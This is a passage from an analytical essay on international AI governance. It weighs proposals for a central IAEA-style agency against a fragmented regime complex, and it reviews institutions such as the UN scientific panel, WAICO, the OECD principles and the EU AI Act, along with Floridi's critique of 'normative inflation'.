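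The forecast has held up. Maas's 2025 book describes a "polycentric and fragmented ecosystem" with no single large institution, according to *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2026). But waiting also has risks. Cihon and colleagues point out that early choices shape later ones. For example, the Kyoto Protocol's targets and timetables came from the Montreal Protocol, and before that from an earlier treaty on air pollution. If that is typical, the institutions being monitored are already narrowing the options for later ones.

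High-level machine intelligence makes this problem worse. In their conference paper, Cihon and colleagues warn that it could change the risks quickly and leave an older institution with too narrow a mandate, and that forum shopping could delay time-sensitive rules. There is therefore reason not to fix a mandate early, but also not to wait. They keep the same two recommendations in their article on this case.

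Most of their considerations rest on one or two historical cases chosen to illustrate a mechanism, and these cases cannot show how often it operates. They also concede that the real obstacle may be geopolitical. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO had the express support of the United States, and may merely have institutionalized its power. If so, the WTO's record is weak evidence of what a central AI body could do without such support.

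### An atomic energy agency for AI

The debate became more concrete after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, 2023) notes that by June 2023 several people wanted a body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear standards, monitors compliance and controls access to materials. The most prominent were Guterres and three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes their idea as regulation of foundational AI, the general-purpose models on which many applications depend.

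In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue that such an agency would not work. They repeat Cihon, Maas and Kemp's point about brittleness but omit the qualification that brittleness depends mostly on design. Their more important objection is that AI differs from nuclear technology. People disagree about what AI policy covers and what counts as harm, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material. Because AI affects so many sectors, a central agency would also need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work.

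This is persuasive against an agency for all of AI, but less so against one that covers only the most advanced models. The claim about bottlenecks is also debatable. Cihon and colleagues describe the supply of computing power as highly concentrated, and Roberts and colleagues themselves mention that the United States uses export controls on semiconductors to slow China's AI development. But software is much easier to copy than uranium, so an agency that controlled chips could limit the training of new models more easily than the spread of existing ones.

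Roberts and colleagues also draw on the IAEA's history. Governments founded the agency in 1957, when they were creating many international institutions, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Agreement that nuclear weapons threatened human existence helped, and Roberts and colleagues saw no such agreement about AI in 2024. A supporter of a central AI institution could draw the opposite lesson, because the IAEA had little power for its first decade but was already in place when states agreed on the treaty.

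Smaller proposals include a scientific panel like the one on climate change and a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Roberts and colleagues find these more realistic, but fear that each new body would dilute authority further.

### Repairing the complex or extending the network

Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen existing institutions. They call AI governance a weak regime complex, because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. They think this is fine in some areas. For example, negotiators on autonomous weapons have little reason to coordinate with the people who write risk management standards for businesses. But where several bodies write general AI principles or technical standards, the overlap weakens each body and lets companies choose whichever principles or standards suit them. A stronger complex would have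 shared targets, more exchange of information, partnerships between institutions and ways to resolve conflicts. The first priority would be expert guidance, which the OECD could provide for now. Since many countries see the OECD as a European club, the G20 could delegate specific projects to it.

Like Keohane and Victor, they compare options that seem politically feasible. But the rivalry that makes a new agency unlikely would also make it hard to agree on how to resolve conflicts, and they admit they doubt whether the G20 would give the OECD a mandate. Their main precedent is climate policy, which they think made more progress after the 2009 Copenhagen conference, once governments encouraged action at many levels. The emissions record since then only partly supports this, since emissions have grown more slowly but have not yet fallen.

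Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, are more content with the present arrangement. They call consolidation premature and ill-suited to a technology that changes so quickly. They prefer a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose group of organisations sets the internet's technical standards, with limited government involvement. In AI governance, a similar network would let other forums continue if one stalls, and duplicated efforts would serve as natural experiments.

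Cihon and colleagues had used internet governance as an example of what goes wrong without a central authority. Different institutions deal with crime, human rights and warfare online, and the UN forum that discusses them together has no mandate to negotiate agreements. Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different parts of the internet. Network operators have good reason to adopt common technical standards because they all benefit when their equipment can communicate, but governments that disagree about surveillance or cyberwarfare have no such shared interest. AI raises problems of both kinds, and Kerry and colleagues accept that it raises many more public policy questions than internet addresses do.

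Another weakness of the comparison is that data rerouted around a failed cable still arrives at the same place, while a company that avoids one standards body by using another may end up with a laxer rule. The network model is also little help when an agreement depends on particular states. Kerry and colleagues say that no broad consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree, and extra forums do not give either government a reason to agree.

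## Which institutions govern AI and how they fit together

By 2024 some of the debate had moved from whether AI needs one central institution to what each of several institutions should do. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, take up this question in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think AI raises too many different problems, and involves too many kinds of actor, for any one body to handle, especially while the major powers are rivals. They expect these powers to split over AI as they have over the internet, which the United States has largely left to companies, the EU regulates to protect privacy and other rights, and the Chinese state controls.

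### The case for separate institutions

Klein and Patrick describe a regime complex as modular, meaning that governments can design each part for a specific purpose. They give three reasons why this suits AI. First, governments have to work on several problems at once, from understanding the science to regulating military uses, and this is easier when different institutions handle different problems. Second, separate institutions can have different members, which helps because some problems need every state to take part, some need only a few capable states, and some need companies to be involved. Third, a regime complex can start without treaties, because governments can agree on voluntary principles first and existing organisations can gradually work these into their activities.

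Klein and Patrick concede that a regime complex has two drawbacks. First, nobody is in charge, so institutions may duplicate some tasks and neglect others, and governments become harder to hold to account. They suggest that countries agree on shared principles early. Second, a regime complex can worsen rivalry because it leaves more room for forum shopping. They think wider participation would help, and praise Britain for inviting China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Both remedies require international cooperation, which is scarce.

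Their four functions for the complex are scientific understanding, norms and standards, shared benefits and collective security. The table lists some of the main institutions by the function they mostly serve, although several serve more than one. Much of the information on membership and legal form comes from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), which compares fifteen AI institutions and agreements.

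| Institution | Main function | Members | Legal force | Key step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Scientific understanding | All UN member states take part | Advisory | The General Assembly created both in August 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Scientific understanding | A small group of like-minded governments | Voluntary | Launch in November 2024, led by the United States |
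| OECD AI Principles | Norms and standards | OECD members and other states that endorse them | Non-binding, with peer review | Adoption in 2019 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Norms and standards | The G7 | Voluntary code for AI developers | Code of conduct in October 2023, then a reporting framework |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Norms and standards | States that ratify it, including non-members | Binding | Open for signature since 2024 |
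| EU AI Act | Norms and standards | EU member states | Binding, with penalties | Adoption in 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Shared benefits | Any sovereign state, under China's proposal | None yet | China's announcement in July 2025 |
| AI summits | Collective security | 28 governments in 2023, 88 countries and organisations in 2026 | Non-binding | New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 |

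### Scientific understanding

The usual model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member states and assesses research without recommending policies. Klein and Patrick think this neutrality would suit AI, because governments disagree so much about regulation. But a full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, because experts and governments review several drafts and governments approve the final text. An AI report produced that way would be out of date when it appeared. The IPCC also works from published research, whereas an AI panel would need companies to give it information about their latest models. Klein and Patrick suggest separate panels for separate questions, as the Montreal Protocol has, and a public registry of new research to fill the time between reports.

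In 2024 they found no existing institution that could do this work. The Global Partnership on AI, with 29 members, had once been a candidate, but it admitted only states that endorsed the OECD's principles. They thought governments would probably turn the expert report commissioned at the British summit into a permanent body. The UN General Assembly created its own panel instead. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

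The panel's access to good evidence is less certain, because it cannot make companies disclose anything. The safety institutes work more directly with the technology, since they test advanced models for governments. But there are only a few of them, and Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that companies still control most evaluations. Britain announced its institute in 2023 with £100 million in funding over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

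### Norms and standards

Klein and Patrick examine two UN agencies that set transport standards, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization. ICAO audits how states apply its safety standards, and its members are all supposed to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules. A similar agency for AI could stop companies from moving to whichever country has the weakest rules. But aviation is a single industry and AI has uses in almost every industry, so Klein and Patrick would rather existing bodies learned to handle AI in their own fields, as the World Health Organization has begun to do. Governments also run both agencies, while private companies develop most AI. And both agencies rest on near-universal treaties, which would be very hard to negotiate now.

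Klein and Patrick therefore expected two tracks. Universal bodies would produce agreements that everyone could accept, while smaller groups would set stricter standards and later invite others to join. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which has no means of enforcement, is an example of the first track. All 193 states that were then members adopted it, including China and Russia, although it opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but had not adopted the Recommendation when Klein and Patrick wrote.

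Their model for such a group is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty, but banks tend to reduce their business with countries on its blacklist, and the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund eventually accepted its standards. Klein and Patrick do not discuss a weakness in the analogy, which is that a bank takes on risk by dealing with a blacklisted country, whereas an AI company may find a country with loose rules attractive. The G7 would also have to agree on the standards, and Chatham House reports that the United States currently prefers to shield its AI industry from any regulation. In September 2026 President Trump convened top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

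### Shared benefits

Two models for sharing the benefits of AI differ in the conditions they place on recipients. Gavi, a partnership that finances vaccines for poor countries, lets governments run their own programmes with few conditions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states access to civilian nuclear technology if they renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. Klein and Patrick expect something in between, because donors will worry about misuse of AI in a way they don't with vaccines. But the nuclear bargain worked partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of weapons, so countries had no other supplier. If Western governments attach strict conditions to AI, developing countries may get it from China instead.

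Klein and Patrick take another precedent from the dispute over plant genes. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, sets rules for permits and payment when companies use another country's genetic resources. They suggest that developing countries could regulate foreign companies' use of their data in a similar way, but add that states agree much less about who owns data than about who owns plants.

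China's proposal for WAICO addresses this function most directly. The organisation would have its headquarters in Shanghai and admit any sovereign state, without asking it to share particular values. In June 2026 Guey and colleagues wrote that it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no clear budget or decision rules. They scored founding documents for their emphasis on various principles and calculated

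orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

where each term is 0, 0.5 or 1. WAICO scores +2 and the EU AI Act −2. None of the eight Western-led instruments in the sample puts strong emphasis on development, while six of the other seven do. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would occupy a position that no existing organisation holds, with universal membership and development as its main purpose.

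The divide between the two groups is convincing, but the empty position is less convincing. The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that stressed all five principles equally would score +1. UNESCO's Recommendation scores +1, is also universal, and gives development the highest rating, so WAICO is fairly close to it. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also acknowledge that they compare China's stated intentions with other bodies' negotiated texts, and that other readers might score the documents differently.

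Developing countries have proposals of their own. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants suggested shared regional pools of computer chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges but does not require governments, companies and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity.

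### Collective security

Klein and Patrick reject the atomic energy agency as a model for much the same reasons as Roberts and colleagues. They also consider export controls, such as those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members agree on which nuclear materials and equipment to restrict. For AI, such controls would again work better on chips than on models. They also put Western governments in an awkward position, since these governments want both to deny China the technology and to persuade it to behave responsibly.

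Klein and Patrick are more hopeful about modest measures. Rival powers could exchange information about military AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about troop deployments, or agree on codes of conduct. Governments could also set up a system for early warning and crisis response. It could be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks, or on the World Health Organization's network for disease outbreaks. The OECD already tracks AI incidents, but Klein and Patrick think a stronger system should include more countries and be able to act on the warnings.

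No such system existed when Guterres spoke in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he called for common baselines for frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A Secretary-General cannot make states negotiate such a framework. Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis. In its view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its own industry, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models.

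### Overlap, links and gaps

Klein and Patrick's functions describe what the institutions should do, but the actual division of labour is less tidy. Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, has studied it in most detail. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) describes a rapid growth of young, partially overlapping institutions and compares them with those in other fields. An earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, uses a new dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. It examines roughly how many institutions there are (scale), how much they differ (diversity), how closely they overlap (density) and whether some rank above others (hierarchy).

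In a related study summarised by Guey and colleagues, Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only weak specialisation by function. The weak specialisation is a problem for Klein and Patrick, whose first argument for a regime complex was the division of labour. In the fields that Pratt studied, organisations that deferred to one another were more likely to specialise, so AI bodies may specialise little because they do not yet defer much to one another. It may also just be because they are new. The study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg ends before the UN panel and WAICO appeared.

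Cihon, Maas and Kemp's three monitoring questions, about conflict, coordination and gaps, give a mixed picture of these institutions.

The clearest conflict is over goals. The Global Partnership on AI required members to share democratic values, while China's proposal explicitly puts sovereignty first and has no such requirement. But a state could join both without breaking either's rules, so this conflict is milder than the one between the FAO's Undertaking and breeders' rights.

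*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes how the G7's framework for AI developers to report how they manage risks can connect to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. If the two cover similar information, a company can prepare much of it once. This shows that the rules are compatible, but not that the G7 and the EU planned them to be. The OECD's principles are a stronger example of coordination, because G20 leaders committed in 2019 to principles drawn from them.

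The UN panel filled a gap that Klein and Patrick had identified a year and a half earlier. Independent testing of frontier models under common rules remains a gap, as Guterres's call for it in November 2026 suggests.

### Normative inflation

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that AI governance has too many institutions and declarations. His paper *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* compares declarations to money. If a central bank prints more currency while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, when governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each one influences behaviour less. Unlike in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the danger is real every time, but people learn that no action will follow the warning.

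Floridi describes three ways this happens. People stop paying attention when every summit is called historic. They lose trust in the institutions when powerful companies and states carry on as before. Because signing requires nothing of them, companies and governments sign and change very little. He thinks this is worse than having no declarations, since the public assumes that somebody is in charge and campaigners use their limited time to draft principles.

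He does not object to all voluntary agreements. Some are iterative, meaning that they prepare the way for binding law, as decades of non-binding guidelines did for European data protection. Others are substitutive, meaning that they take the place of law. He proposes four signs of an iterative agreement:

- a sunset clause or a scheduled review
- a timeline for a binding successor
- duties for specific actors
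- monitoring or reporting

By this test he classes UNESCO's Recommendation and the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits as substitutive. Only the OECD's principles arguably pass, because governments review one another's progress and the drafters of the EU AI Act drew on the principles. This is a little harsh on UNESCO, whose Recommendation has a section on monitoring, though it mostly asks governments to evaluate themselves.

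Governance of new fields often starts out fragmented, as it did for trade, the environment, and nuclear technology, where it took from 1945 to 1968 to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Floridi argues that AI differs because it changes within months, whereas nuclear technology developed over decades, which gave institutions time to catch up. He also argues that the states and companies best placed to consolidate AI governance gain the most from leaving it fragmented, so it may never consolidate on its own.

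Floridi's point about self-interest is stronger than his point about speed, because self-interest can explain why governments might never agree, while speed explains only why delay is harmful. Self-interest is also consistent with what Chatham House reports about the United States and China. But Floridi offers little direct evidence that each new declaration has had less influence than the one before. His closest parallel is the fifteen years of self-regulation by digital companies, which ended when the EU passed binding laws. He accepts that his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely, and three years after the first summit it is too early to tell whether they do.

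Others are less worried by the numbers. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought some fragmentation was a natural result of working towards shared norms, but warned that reconciling overlapping requirements is hardest for small organisations. Aleksei Turobov and colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argue that different rules can achieve equivalent results. Their examples are supervised trials of new products in the Asia-Pacific region, mandatory safeguards for algorithms in Southeast Asia and representative datasets in the African Union. However, these seem to address rather different risks, since a representative dataset can make a system fairer to African users but does not replace a safety test.

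### Voluntary commitments and clashing rules

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI governance fits the description of a regime complex. They expect legal inconsistencies to emerge because the major powers have different goals and will choose the forums that suit them. Such inconsistencies led to rule changes in the plant case, but there is some reason to doubt that they will do so for AI. Gene banks had to find a solution because the Convention on Biological Diversity gave states legal control over samples that the banks were used to giving away. A government that endorses two inconsistent AI declarations breaks no law, so it can leave the inconsistency unresolved. This doubt is an inference from the plant case, not an established finding about AI.

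The 1983 Undertaking on plant genetic resources was also voluntary, but some governments still entered reservations because it conflicted with breeders' rights under a binding treaty. So perhaps only one of two rules has to be binding for a conflict between them to matter. If so, AI institutions should behave most like the plant regime complex where they meet binding law, which at present mainly means the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention.

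Two articles of the convention support this. When Klein and Patrick wrote, the negotiators were still divided over whether it should cover private companies. Under Article 3 of the final text, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations to companies directly or deal with the risks by other means. Trade negotiators who could not agree on one method of protecting plant varieties had similarly let countries choose their own. Article 27 of the convention is a savings clause under which EU members apply EU rules among themselves on matters that the convention also covers. Negotiators of binding AI rules thus used two of the techniques that Raustiala and Victor described, but they did so to avoid a clash. There is no sign yet of the later stage, in which a clash forces governments to rewrite the rules.

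Binding law can also give voluntary texts more weight. According to Chatham House, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's non-binding code of practice for general-purpose models. The code sets out how companies can meet their legal duties under the AI Act. The EU's influence has limits, because many countries that might have copied its approach have turned elsewhere, some to bilateral deals with the United States or China.

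Forum shopping does not depend on binding rules. China can propose a new organisation, and other states can join it, whether or not the existing ones have legal force. This part of the 2004 account therefore applies to AI more easily than the part about legal conflict.

What counts as an institution also matters. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of civil aviation, notes that most research on regime complexes has looked at treaties and intergovernmental organisations, and proposes a wider concept that includes informal and private rules. Floridi also uses the term in this wider sense, because AI companies make many of the rules, for example when they decide how to test a model before release. The wider concept describes AI governance better, but Raustiala and Victor's conjectures were about governments negotiating with one another, and a company can rewrite its own safety policy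 without governments' consent.
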